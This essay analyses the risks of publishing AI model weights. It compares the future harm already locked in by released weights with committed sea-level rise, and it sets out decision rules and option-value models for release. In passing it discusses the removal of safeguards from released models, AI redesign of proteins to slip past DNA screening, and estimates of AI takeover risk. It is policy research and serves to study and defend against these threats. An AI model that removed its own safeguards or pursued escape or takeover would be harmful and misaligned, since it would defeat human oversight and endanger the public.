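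In biology, the closest thing to a software patch is a vaccine, which takes much longer to develop. Developers produced Covid-19 vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine, yet eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020 and the first vaccinations with fully tested products. Making and distributing enough for the whole world took considerably longer. An adaptation buffer of four to seven months would be long enough for about twenty to thirty weekly browser updates, but not long enough to develop one vaccine. AISI warns against applying the gap it measured to anything other than hacking, so the buffer in biology could be shorter or longer.

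Other defences try to stop an attack before it begins. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialised companies. With DNA synthesis screening, the company compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. This protects against misuse of any AI model and against attackers who use no AI. Unlike safeguards inside a released model, screening also stays under the control of people who can improve it.

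The main difficulty is getting every company to take part, because a customer refused by one company can try another. In 2024, the US government published a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that screen orders. A year later, before the rules were established, an executive order called for officials to revise or replace them. Political delays of this length are common, and they can easily last longer than the time between the release of a hosted model and the release of its open-weight equivalent.

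Screening software can be patched. In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised their DNA. The team had told the screening companies privately beforehand, much as researchers do with software flaws, and most of the companies improved their programs. The updated programs still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work, and better screening does not make a pathogen that gets past it any less dangerous.

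A biological attack requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill, none of which comes with the weights. These obstacles may delay misuse for years and give slow defences time to catch up. But they are less dependable than a software patch, because nobody can be sure how much of that skill a future model, or an old one with better scaffolding, could replace.

Newer releases cannot make up for weak defences here. Once several open-weight models offer the same dangerous help, each adds less risk, but anyone who has kept a copy of one can still get that help. Most of the added danger would come from the first release with that ability, and no later decision could reduce it.

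## Committed sea-level rise compared with released weights

Climate scientists have methods for estimating how much future harm past decisions have already made unavoidable, and they have applied them in detail to sea-level rise. These methods can make the same question about released weights more precise, although the two cases differ in important ways.

### Why the sea keeps rising

If people stopped emitting greenhouse gases tomorrow, the air would soon stop getting much warmer, but the sea would keep rising for centuries. The ocean has absorbed 91% of the excess energy the Earth has taken in since the 1970s, and the atmosphere only 1%, according to Allan, Arias and colleagues in *Frequently Asked Questions*, which accompanies the 2021 report of the UN's climate panel. Heat moves slowly from the surface into the deep ocean, so the deep ocean will keep warming long after the air has stopped.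 Water expands as it warms, and this expansion caused about half of the sea-level rise between 1971 and 2018.

Melting ice caused much of the rest. Large masses of ice can take hundreds or thousands of years to adjust to a new temperature. Allan and colleagues note that some of the sea-level rise of the early 1900s came from glaciers still responding to warming in the 1800s.

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica hold enough water to raise the sea by about 65 metres, and once they begin to shrink, the loss can speed itself up. The top of Greenland's ice is high enough to sit in very cold air. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. In parts of Antarctica, the ice rests on rock below sea level that slopes downward inland. When the edge retreats there, more ice flows into the ocean and the edge retreats further.

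Floating ice shelves slow this flow by holding back the glaciers behind them. *Committed Antarctic Ice Sheet mass loss* (Lin, 2026) describes how warm seawater can thin a shelf from below until it breaks up and the glaciers slide faster. With very high emissions, Antarctica alone could add up to 25 centimetres to global sea level by 2100.

An ice sheet takes tens of thousands of years to grow back, so even removing carbon dioxide from the air would not lower the sea for a very long time. Surface temperatures would begin to fall within a few years, according to Allan and colleagues, but the sea would keep rising for many centuries. Emissions make little difference to sea level over the next few decades. According to NASA's *The Seas Will Keep Rising, Even If the Planet Cools* (2026), the sea will rise another 10 to 15 centimetres by 2050 on any emissions path.

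### What happens if emissions stop

Ordinary projections assume that emissions continue for most of the century, so they cannot show how much future sea-level rise is already inevitable because of past emissions. Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions*, separated the effects of past and future emissions by modelling what happens if emissions stop at different dates.

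They began with five standard scenarios, ranging from very strong cuts to very high emissions. They then made nine versions of each, in which emissions of carbon dioxide, methane and the other main greenhouse gases drop abruptly to zero at the start of a different decade from 2020 to 2100. Other pollutants decline over 45 years, because some of them cool the Earth and removing them suddenly would make the temperature jump. Together with the unchanged scenarios, this gave 50 emissions paths.

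The team ran each scenario through MAGICC, a climate model simple enough to run hundreds of times with different settings. They compared the sea level in 2300 with the average for 1995 to 2014. The table gives the median result in metres for three of the scenarios and, for current policies, the likely range, which covers the middle two-thirds of the runs.

| Emissions stop in | Very strong cuts | Current policies (likely range) | Very high emissions |
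|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.29 | 0.29 (0.20–0.41) | 0.29 |
| 2030 | 0.36 | 0.37 (0.25–0.52) | 0.39 |
| 2050 | 0.42 | 0.58 (0.41–0.88) | 0.76 |
| 2070 | 0.44 | 0.84 (0.57–1.38) | 1.62 |
| 2090 | 0.44 | 1.08 (0.69–1.77) | 3.02 |

Emissions up to 2020 had already committed the world to 0.29 metres of sea-level rise by 2300. Thirty more years of emissions under current policies would double this to 0.58 metres, and emissions until 2090 would raise it to 1.08 metres. With very strong cuts, the commitment would level off at 0.44 metres, so about 0.6 metres of the rise is still avoidable. The Met Office's *Deep emission cuts before mid-century* (2025) notes that differences of this size can determine whether some low-lying coasts and islands remain habitable.

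By 2030, the three scenarios have committed the world to almost the same sea-level rise, so anyone who judged the policies by their first ten years would see hardly any difference between them. By 2090, very high emissions have committed the world to about seven times as much rise as very strong cuts have.

These figures understate the full commitment, because the sea will still be rising in 2300. Nauels and colleagues stopped there because more detailed models provide too little data on later centuries to calibrate MAGICC. The estimate also depends on whether emissions stop or warming stays constant. ICCI's *Returning Closer to 1°C or Below is Essential for Polar Ice Sheets* (2025), from a group that campaigns on the world's ice, summarises research in which today's warming of about 1.2°C continues indefinitely, which would probably raise the sea by several metres over the coming centuries.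 In the zero-emissions runs, by contrast, some of the warming fades because methane does not stay in the air for long.

The ice sheets are the largest source of uncertainty. If emissions stay very high until 2090, the top of the 90% range is about 7 metres of sea-level rise, more than twice the middle result. A second sea-level model the team ran for comparison responded less to emission cuts than MAGICC did. Neither model can represent every process in the ice.

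### Options that a delay removes

A commitment in metres describes what will happen if people do nothing further about it. Martínez Montero, Brede and colleagues (2023), in *Lost options commitment*, ask instead what future generations could still do. Their method starts with a list of long-term policies, a target and a time horizon. They take the state of the climate in a given year, run every policy forward from it in a model and count the policies that miss the target:

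share of options lost = policies that miss the target within the horizon / all policies on the list

Each of the 45 policies on their list combines one of three speeds for cutting emissions, one of three levels of carbon dioxide removal, and one of five options for solar geoengineering, which means putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. One of the five options is to do no geoengineering. The target is to keep the sea from rising more than 3 metres above its pre-industrial level in the next 2,000 years.

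If emissions stay very high until 2050, more than half of the policies fail. If emissions follow a path like that of current policies, most still work in 2050, but all of those rely on carbon dioxide removal or long-lasting geoengineering. A generation could therefore have dozens of options left and still depend on technologies that nobody has used at the necessary scale.

Lost options can also come back. In a scenario with early emissions cuts, people start removing carbon dioxide around 2075, and by 2090 every policy on the list meets the target again.

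Martínez Montero and colleagues repeated the calculation for 30 horizons between 500 and 4,000 years. Longer horizons raised the share of options lost, because a slow rise may stay under 3 metres for 500 years and pass it later. Beyond about 2,500 years, the share hardly changed. Most of the committed rise had happened by then, and sea level never rose 3 metres under policies that kept temperatures low enough. A horizon of about 2,500 years is therefore long enough to assess this target.

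The share lost also depends on which policies are counted. Martínez Montero and colleagues give each policy equal weight, however expensive or risky it is. Adding ten slight variations of a successful policy would therefore lower the share lost without giving anyone a meaningful new option.

### The same test for released weights

The equivalent question for AI is what the weights already public would eventually enable if developers released no more from today. AI has no established counterpart to MAGICC that could calculate this, but the quantity is definable.

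Let cᵢ(t) be the most that people can do with published model i, using the methods and hardware available at time t. If releases stop at time T, the commitment over the next H years is

C(T, H) = the largest cᵢ(T + H) among the models published by T

The growth still to come is what people will eventually be able to do with the model minus what they can already do at time T. Its size depends on who is using the model, because a government laboratory can get more out of it than a hobbyist can.

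The size of the commitment from weights already released depends on what else is assumed to stop along with new releases. If developers of hosted models carry on, their newer models can generate training examples for the old weights, much as Google's Gemini helped train an older Qwen model to reason. The commitment would be smaller if all AI research stopped, because this source of improvement would disappear.

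It is hard to estimate how much more capable the models whose weights were public in December 2026 will become. Llama 3.1 405B improved greatly in mathematics after its release, but gpt-oss gained little when OpenAI tried to make it better at hacking. GLM-5.3 has already been trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, so fewer easy gains may remain in that skill, at least until someone invents a new method.

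The spread of existing abilities is more predictable. If memory gets cheaper, more people will be able to run GLM-5.3, even if nobody improves it and developers stop releasing weights.

The lost-options method also applies to released weights. Publication immediately removes every option that depends on the developer's control of the model, leaving only outside defences such as faster patching or DNA screening. There may be many of these, but they all depend on companies or public bodies doing things they have so far done slowly or incompletely. Similarly, a world that follows current policies until 2050 would still have options for limiting sea-level rise, but only difficult ones.

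### How far the two cases match

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, and a tonne has the same effect whichever country emits it. Global warming is roughly proportional to the total people have emitted, which is why governments can speak of a carbon budget. Published weights also accumulate, since copies of old models remain available, but their effects do not add up in the same way. A criminal who has one very good model gains little from fifty worse ones. The formula above therefore uses the best model instead of adding up all the models.

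The work people do around the weights does add up, including training examples, scaffolding and techniques for removing safeguards. People can often apply a new technique to many of the models already public. This makes a halt in releases quite different from a halt in emissions. After emissions stop, the ocean and ice are still responding to past emissions, but what happens after releases stop also depends on what people do next, because they go on improving the old models.

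The two harms also grow differently. Sea level changes gradually, and the effects of different policies diverge late. ICCI's *Today's Emissions Choices Cause Stark Differences in Future Sea-Level Rise from Antarctica* (2025) summarises a study in which Antarctica's contribution differs little between scenarios before 2100. After that the scenarios diverge sharply, and under very high emissions Antarctica adds as much as 6 metres by 2300. Scientists can detect early signs of some of the later rise, for example by measuring how fast an ice shelf is thinning.

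A set of weights tends to improve in steps, each time someone invents a better method. No instrument can detect these inventions in advance, so a year of flat test scores is poor evidence about the following year.

Both sea-level rise and released weights can cause damage suddenly. A sea wall protects a town until water comes over the top, and a small rise in the average sea level makes that much more frequent. According to Allan and colleagues, floods recently expected once in a hundred years will come every year by 2050 at 20–25% of locations in some regions. Similarly, a model that can complete nine of the ten steps in an attack may do no damage by itself until it can also complete the tenth.

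The lag between decision and harm is far shorter for weights, at most about two years in the known cases, so the decision-makers are easier to hold to account. The people who will live with the sea level of 2300 have no say in today's emissions, and everyone responsible for those emissions will be dead by then. A developer that publishes weights this year will probably still exist when misuse appears. A court could order it to pay damages, and it could apply what it learned to its next release.

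A short lag also leaves less time to prepare. Nauels and colleagues point out that some responses to rising seas, such as moving communities inland, can take centuries to plan and complete. The sea rises slowly enough to make such plans worthwhile. A new way to get more capability from old weights could spread online within days, before most of the organisations at risk had heard of it.

Scientists know much more about how high the sea could rise than about what could follow from releasing a model's weights. The amount of ice on land sets an upper limit on the rise, and traces of past sea levels show how ice sheets behaved over hundreds of thousands of years. The likely range of sea-level rise from emissions under current policies until 2090 is still wide, at 0.69 to 1.77 metres. Lin lists several processes that today's simulations leave out, including how ice cracks and how lakes and rivers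 beneath it change.

AI has no comparable record, because open-weight models capable of serious damage are too new for anyone to know how much they will improve over the long term. Any set of weights must have a limit to how much it can improve, but there are only rough guides to where that limit lies. There is also no known horizon, like the 2,500 years in the sea-level study, after which a longer view would make no difference.

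The last difference is that the effects of released weights can be easier to offset. Sea walls and software patches both protect people without removing the source of the harm. But a browser company can ship a patch to most of its users in days, while coastal defences take years to build and some places cannot be defended. Newer models can also make an old one irrelevant, whereas new carbon dioxide emissions do not make earlier emissions harmless.

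### One source among many

In February 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from motor vehicles. It argued in part that these emissions have too little effect on sea level to matter. The EPA calculated that eliminating all emissions from American road vehicles starting in 2027 would reduce sea-level rise by 1.4 centimetres by 2100.

Wong (2026), in *Modeling the Sea-Level Change from U.S. Vehicle Emissions*, repeated the calculation with the sea-level model that the EPA had used, which Wong had helped to create. The result for 2100 was almost the same, 1.45 centimetres (95% range 0.40 to 5.16), so the dispute is more about the time horizon than the modelling. Wong also continued the calculation to 2200, by which time the difference had grown to 6.39 centimetres (range 2.35 to 21.18).

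The total rise also grows, from 76 centimetres between 2027 and 2100 to 254 centimetres between 2027 and 2200 in Wong's main scenario. Removing the vehicles' emissions would prevent about 1.9% of the rise by 2100 and 2.5% by 2200. The model tends towards high projections, but even if its figures are too high, a source can look negligible as a share of the total at any date and still cause a rise that matters to people on the coast.

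Developers make a similar argument when they compare a new model with those already public and find that it adds little. The reply for emissions is that many small sources make up the total, so cutting each of them helps. But withholding one model's weights can have no effect or a very large one, depending on what other developers do.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a developer publishes a model that scores 100 on some index of hacking ability, and that a model becomes dangerous at 108. Better elicitation raises the score of a published model after t years by

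10(1 − e⁻ᵗ)

The gain is 6.3 points in the first year and approaches 10 in the long run. The model passes its safety test on release day, eight points below the limit of 108, and would pass again a year later, at 106.3. It reaches the limit when 10(1 − e⁻ᵗ) = 8, so e⁻ᵗ = 0.2 and t = ln 5, or about 1.6 years.

The best rival open-weight model scores 96 on the day the first model is released, and rival developers keep publishing better ones, raising the top rival score by 14 points a year. At that rate, a rival reaches 108 after 0.86 years (96 + 14t = 108), about nine months before the first model does. Withholding the first model would therefore not delay the danger, so its release seems to commit the world to very little.

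Suppose that all developers agree to stop publishing weights at some date, and that elicitation improves the rivals' published models just as it improves the first one. While releases continue, this extra improvement does not change the crossing date, because elicitation never adds more than 10 points a year to an old rival and so the newest rival is always the best. After a halt, it changes the crossing date greatly. The table shows how long it takes for any public model to reach 108.

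| When releases stop | If the first model is public | If its developer withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.86 years | 0.86 years |
| After six months | 1.19 years | 1.19 years |
| After three months | 1.61 years | 2.15 years |
| On release day | 1.61 years | Never |

For example, if releases stop after six months, the newest rival scores 103. It needs five more points, which is half of what elicitation can eventually add, and gaining them takes another ln 2 (about 0.69) years.

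The release does not change when the danger arrives if the halt comes late or never. With a halt on release day, the danger arrives only because of the release, since the best rival would level off at 106. If the developer had withheld its model, a halt at any time in the first 52 days would have kept every public model below 108 permanently, which no halt can do once the model is out.

The four halt dates can also be treated as the policies in a lost-options calculation, where the target is that no public model reaches 108 within the horizon. Over one year, only the policy of never stopping fails, so the share lost is 25% whether or not the developer publishes the model. Over two years, the share lost is 50% if the developer withholds the model and 100% if it publishes. A government that looked only one year ahead would therefore conclude that the release had removed none of its options.

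This example leaves out defences, which could reverse the result. Suppose better defences raise the danger level by one point a year, so that it is 108 + t after t years. Rivals that keep improving then reach it after 0.92 years, only slightly later than before. The first model never reaches it, because its score levels off while the danger level keeps rising. If defences do not improve, as would largely be the case against a new pathogen, the original result holds.

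### Where the comparison helps

The climate comparison is most useful for showing what a forecast about released weights should contain. A claim that a model will become dangerous, or that it never will, means little without a time horizon and a list of what else is assumed to continue, such as research on elicitation or the release of rival models. Nauels and colleagues state their equivalent assumptions exactly, so other scientists can change one and see how the result changes. AI forecasters could do the same even while their numbers remain rough.

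The comparison also helps in judging a halt to new releases. If a government stopped them, the danger from models already released would keep growing, just as the sea would keep rising after emissions stopped. The halt could still be worthwhile, because it would prevent later models from adding to the committed harm. But people might see little benefit in the first years and wrongly decide that it had failed.

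The comparison misleads when it makes harm from a release sound as inevitable as sea-level rise. People who believe the harm is inevitable may give up on defences that would work.

The word "commitment" also suggests something to minimise, which fits sea-level rise better than released weights. Sea-level rise does far more harm than good, but the methods that make old weights more dangerous often make them more useful too. A law firm or a hospital may benefit from the same improvement as a criminal. A small commitment could therefore mean only that a model is not much use to anyone.

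The comparison also fits better where defences improve slowly. It fits best for help with biological weapons, and it overstates how long the danger lasts for software that is updated often.

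## Which capability a release decision should count

In the invented example, a model scores 100 on release day, and better elicitation later raises its score above the danger level of 108. Whether the developer should release the model's weights depends on which of three rules it applies.

Let c(t) be the greatest capability people can get from the weights t years after release, and K the level at which that capability becomes dangerous. Let A(H) be the added harm expected over H years, which is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it doesn't. Let L be the most added harm the decision-maker will accept.

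| Rule | Publish if | Result for the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Release-day rule | c(0) < K | Publish, since 100 is below 108 |
| Eventual-capability rule | c(H) < K | Publish if H is one year (106.3), withhold if it is two (108.6) |
| Added-harm rule | A(H) < L | Depends on whether rivals keep publishing |

### The case for and against each rule

The best argument for the release-day rule is that two teams who disagree about c(0), the capability at release, can settle the dispute by running the test again, whereas a dispute over a forecast of c(5), the capability five years later, can't be settled until then. The rule also prevents a developer from using an optimistic forecast to get around a failed test. The rule's main failure is that it ignores later improvements, such as the reasoning ability that other people trained into Llama 3.1 405B.

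A safety margin can partly account for how much a model improves after its weights are released. Tse and colleagues recommend setting a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and measuring what a well-resourced team could make the model do by fine-tuning it. But choosing the size of the margin still requires forecasting that improvement.

Under the eventual-capability rule, the developer openly forecasts how capable the model could become, using training compute as a rough guide to the upper limit. This rule has the advantage of including delayed harms, which the developer can prevent only by not publishing the weights.

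This rule's main flaw is that it doesn't account for changes in the rest of the world. Later sellers of WormGPT used other models, so withholding GPT-J might only have delayed that trade. How dangerous a capability is can also change. Tse and colleagues weigh a model's capability together with who can use it, in what setting, and how well society can withstand the harm. The same capability could therefore be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable a few years later, once defences have improved.

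The best argument for the added-harm rule is that it counts only what the decision can change. If a harm would happen anyway, withholding the model does not prevent it and loses the benefits of release. The rule can also account for later elicitation, rival models and better defences through their effect on A(H).

The main problem with assessing marginal risk is that a baseline that rises with each release can hide growth in total risk, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases only against earlier ones "a slippery slope".

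The post *Marginal risk is BS* compares AI developers to a careless biology laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Carelessness at other laboratories would not reduce that chance. The comparison is fair where risks add up, since each laboratory is a separate source of accidents, but less fair where a second model only gives criminals capabilities they already have from the first.

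The added-harm rule uses the right quantity, A(H), but estimating it requires the other two. A developer needs a forecast of eventual capability to estimate A(H), and the release-day test is its best evidence for that forecast.

### The value of waiting

A developer can also host the model and postpone the decision, since it can publish the weights later but can't withdraw them once they are published. Option value is the benefit of keeping such a choice open until people know more.

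Economists developed the idea for decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that preserving a natural area has an extra value when development is irreversible and people may later learn more about what they would lose. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who base their decision on the average of the forest's possible values will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

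The average ignores what planners could do with better information. If they wait and the forest turns out to be valuable, they can keep it, and if it doesn't, they can still build the road. OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses that waiting has this advantage only if it brings new information.

### A two-period example

Suppose publishing a model brings benefits worth 10 in each of two years. There is a 10% chance people will find a way to use it for harm worth 150, and everyone will know by the end of the first year whether such a way exists.

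Publishing now is worth 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 5. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the developer gets nothing in the first year and publishes in the second only if the model proves safe. A developer that considered only "now or never" would publish, because 5 is more than 0, but waiting is better by 4.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes two measures. That 4 is the first, the gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with the better of publishing now and never publishing. The second, quasi-option value, is the value of the information to someone who has already decided to wait. Without new information, publishing in the second year would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the developer would not publish. Waiting would then be worth 0, so the information is worth 9. Both measures lead to the same decision here.

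The answer depends heavily on the chance of harm, and publishing at once is better if that chance is below 1 in 14. Getting such basic estimates right may matter more than adding option value. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

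Substitutes can also reverse the result. Let s be the probability that another model will cause the same harm anyway. The developer's release then adds the harm only if no substitute appears, so publishing now is worth

20 − 15(1 − s) = 5 + 15s

Waiting also becomes slightly more valuable. If the model is dangerous but a substitute causes the harm anyway, the developer can publish in the second year and gain 10 without adding harm. This case has a probability of 0.1s, so waiting is worth 9 + s. The two values are equal when 14s = 4, so publishing now is better if s is above about 0.29. A developer might therefore publish immediately even if it thinks a harmful substitute will probably never appear.

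The example assumes that users gain as much from this model when they also have the substitute. If the substitute appears after a year, before any harm, and serves them equally well, the values of publishing and waiting both fall by 10s and the threshold stays the same. If it appears immediately, publishing is worth 5(1 − s) and waiting is worth 9(1 − s), so waiting is better for any s below 1.

It also assumes that waiting brings no benefits in the first year. Suppose the developer offers a hosted version that is perfectly safe and provides half the benefits of open release. Waiting is then worth 14.5 + 0.5s, and publishing is better only if s is above about 0.66.

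The value of s is hard to estimate because it depends partly on what other developers think. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies which count their competitors' expected models may all act recklessly because each expects the others to. For example, suppose two developers have equivalent models that would serve the same people. Each counts benefits of 10 a year for its own users and thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will publish. To each, publishing now seems to be worth 11 and waiting 9.4, so both publish. Because the models are equivalent, the public gets the benefits of only one, worth 5 after the expected harm, when it could have had 9 if both had waited. A government that can regulate both developers should therefore treat the two releases as one decision.

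### What a developer can learn by waiting

The example's most generous assumption is that a year of waiting reveals the truth. Suppose instead that it reveals a real danger only with probability d. If the danger stays hidden, the developer publishes in the second year and loses 140, which is the harm of 150 minus the benefit of 10. Without substitutes, waiting is worth

9 − 14(1 − d)

This is better than publishing now only if d is above 5/7, or about 71%. That is a high threshold for one year of testing, because testers can try elicitation methods invented during the year but can't find out what later methods will do.

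Some harms may also become apparent only through use. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because society discovers the harms sooner and can respond to them. The argument is weaker for released weights. Economic Policy's summary of the study, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, explains that learning from use helps less if people can't reverse the technology's introduction.

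*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can expand a technology but never shrink it. Some information about the technology's dangers comes from expanding it and some from the passage of time. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may suffer less from the harms or gain more from success than society does.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company may expand by each date and adjusting the cap as the regulator learns more. The company may expand more slowly if its private information gives it a reason to, and in the model this never leaves society worse off. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the cap later.

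Publishing weights fits this policy poorly because no cap has any effect afterwards. A staged release like GLM-5.3's fits better because the developer learns from real use and can still stop. But the developer learns little about what people will do when they can fine-tune the weights freely.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing, because other people can use the time to prepare. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when a dangerous technology can become safe over time, for example when researchers develop a vaccine. If nobody learns more or becomes better prepared during a delay, waiting only postpones the benefits.

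### Who finds a substitute first

The two-period example has a single probability of a substitute, but some people will find one sooner than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference with three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency or a large criminal organisation; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders, many of whom have few resources.

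The developer can choose one of four policies:

- Controlled access: the model stays on the developer's servers or behind some other gate.
- Defenders first: selected defenders get the model before the public does.
- Safeguarded open release: the developer publishes the weights with default safeguards, which sophisticated attackers can remove.
- Minimally restricted open release: the developer publishes the weights with few safeguards.

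Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute at some random time. At a rate of λ per year, the chance of still lacking one after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for these attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After a year, the attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance, so withholding the model delays defenders more. Opportunistic attackers have hardly any other way to get the capability, so an open release gives them almost all of it.

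Commey adds up the benefits of each policy, subtracts the harm and gives later years less weight. Open releases also carry a one-time cost because nobody can recall the weights. In a simplified version of the model, the advantage of open release over controlled access is

G + M × λ/(λ + ρ)

G is the advantage of open release over control if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute for the model, and it is negative if control would be better in that case. M is the total harm these attackers would do if they had the model from the first day, and ρ is the discount rate, which sets how much less each later year counts. The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) is the share of M that would happen even under control. This share rises with λ, which is higher when these attackers find substitutes faster, so open release looks better the faster they find them.

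If θ = −G/M is between 0 and 1, the two policies are equally good at

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

For example, if θ is 0.6 and ρ is 0.35, λ* is 0.525. Control is then better than open release only if sophisticated attackers need more than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. Control is always better if opportunistic misuse or the one-time cost is high enough, and open release is always better if open access is valuable enough.

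Giving defenders the model first helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and τ is the length of their head start in years. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds only about 11% of the time. With Commey's baseline values, the best head start is 1.72 years and succeeds about 72% of the time.

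With these values, defenders first is the best policy, slightly ahead of safeguarded open release. Commey chose the values as illustrations rather than estimating them from data, so he also tested 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open release is best in 43.6% of them, defenders first in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%.

Each figure is the share of a set of assumptions under which a policy wins, not the probability that the policy is right. These shares change considerably with the ranges the analyst picks for the inputs. Controlled access won in 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them, almost as many as safeguarded open release, which won in 33.4% with the wider ranges. The table shows how often controlled access wins when each of four inputs is in the lowest or highest quarter of its original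 range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-time losses from the controlled system itself | 25.8% | 12.7% |

The amount of opportunistic misuse matters more to a release decision than how fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes, although arguments about withholding models often focus on the latter. Nobody has measured either well.

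Commey's model also treats the help each group gets from the weights as fixed, which leaves out later gains from fine-tuning and scaffolding. An analyst could include the harm from those gains in the one-time cost of open release. In the baseline, that cost is 0.38 for a safeguarded release, equivalent to about 0.13 a year, compared with 0.62 a year for opportunistic misuse without safeguards. Counting later gains would not necessarily favour control, because defenders could also get more out of the weights.

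The discount rate of 35% a year makes late harms count for much less. Harm after t years has a weight of e^(−0.35t), which is about 0.50 after two years, 0.35 after three and 0.03 after ten. If WormGPT had been the only harm from GPT-J, its two-year lag would have halved its weight in the decision. Commey used this same rate in all the combinations.

The same rate would make publishing now the better choice in the two-period example, even with no chance of a substitute. Second-year benefits and harms would count at e^(−0.35), or about 0.70 of their value, making publishing now worth 6.5 and waiting 6.3. Discounting also reduces late benefits, such as those of a specialised model built years later. It favours publication when the benefits come early and the harms come late.

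### Deaths now against larger risks later

A release decision may need to count harms well beyond misuse of the model itself. In June 2025, Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that it would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) considered what would happen if developers published the weights of models that could help amateurs this much.

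Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that such releases would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only hosted models had this ability and their safeguards against biological misuse were good. Most of these deaths would come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Greenblatt puts the Covid-19 death toll at about 30 million and estimates that the releases would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

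An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 with pandemics of that size would take an increase of about 0.33 points, though deadlier pandemics could account for some of the difference. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent people would attempt such an attack. One widely reported attack could also inspire others.

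At a value of $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, so by this comparison alone, developers should not publish such models.

But Greenblatt also thinks that open weights reduce a much larger risk, that of losing control of far more powerful AI systems. Researchers outside the leading companies can fine-tune open-weight models and study their internals, which helps them find ways to make AI safe. Open release also shows more people what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity killed by AI at perhaps 20%. On this view, reducing that risk probably outweighs the deaths from biological attacks.

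This argument depends mainly on the size of the larger risk. Twenty percent of about 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If a year of open releases reduced this by one part in 16,000, it would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset the deaths expected from that year's releases. An increase of the same size would double those expected deaths, and Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also speed up the development of more powerful AI. Nobody can measure an effect this small, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about whether open releases raise or lower the larger risk overall.

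One reader of the post objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could publish small models and offer the most dangerous ones only through hosted access, with little loss to safety research. Another reader doubted there were many terrorists who wanted to do as much damage as possible, since they had not used the other ways they already had. Greenblatt agreed there were few, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify the estimate.

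*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a forum post that generally favours open release, argues that people worry too much about terrorists compared with states, and that a more central danger is that a country such as North Korea could become able to kill billions of people. In Commey's terms, a state is a sophisticated attacker and may find a substitute for a withheld model, so withholding one model would do less to stop a state than to stop an amateur.

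Greenblatt did not call for developers to publish such models, and described doing so as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. The post also argues that developers who publish them should at least support better DNA synthesis screening and filter virology out of the training data, which might reduce the risk by a factor of two or three. Open release would probably become harmful overall once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by 1.5 times, or survive and copy themselves without human help. It would also become much more dangerous if models could speed up the development of new biological weapons. The case for open weights would also weaken if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to hosted models.

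### Lasting costs of withholding

Option value favours waiting because publication is irreversible, but waiting can also have effects that nobody can undo. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. If a hospital could have used a model this year, publishing it next year will not help this year's patients, and the model may be out of date by then.

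Concentrated power could last longer. While a few companies control the most capable models, they collect revenue and data, and customers build businesses around those models. The companies may also gain influence over the governments meant to regulate them. Publishing an old model later would not undo all of this. Tse and colleagues count the spread of power among the main benefits of open weights, since more countries and organisations can then develop, examine and govern AI.

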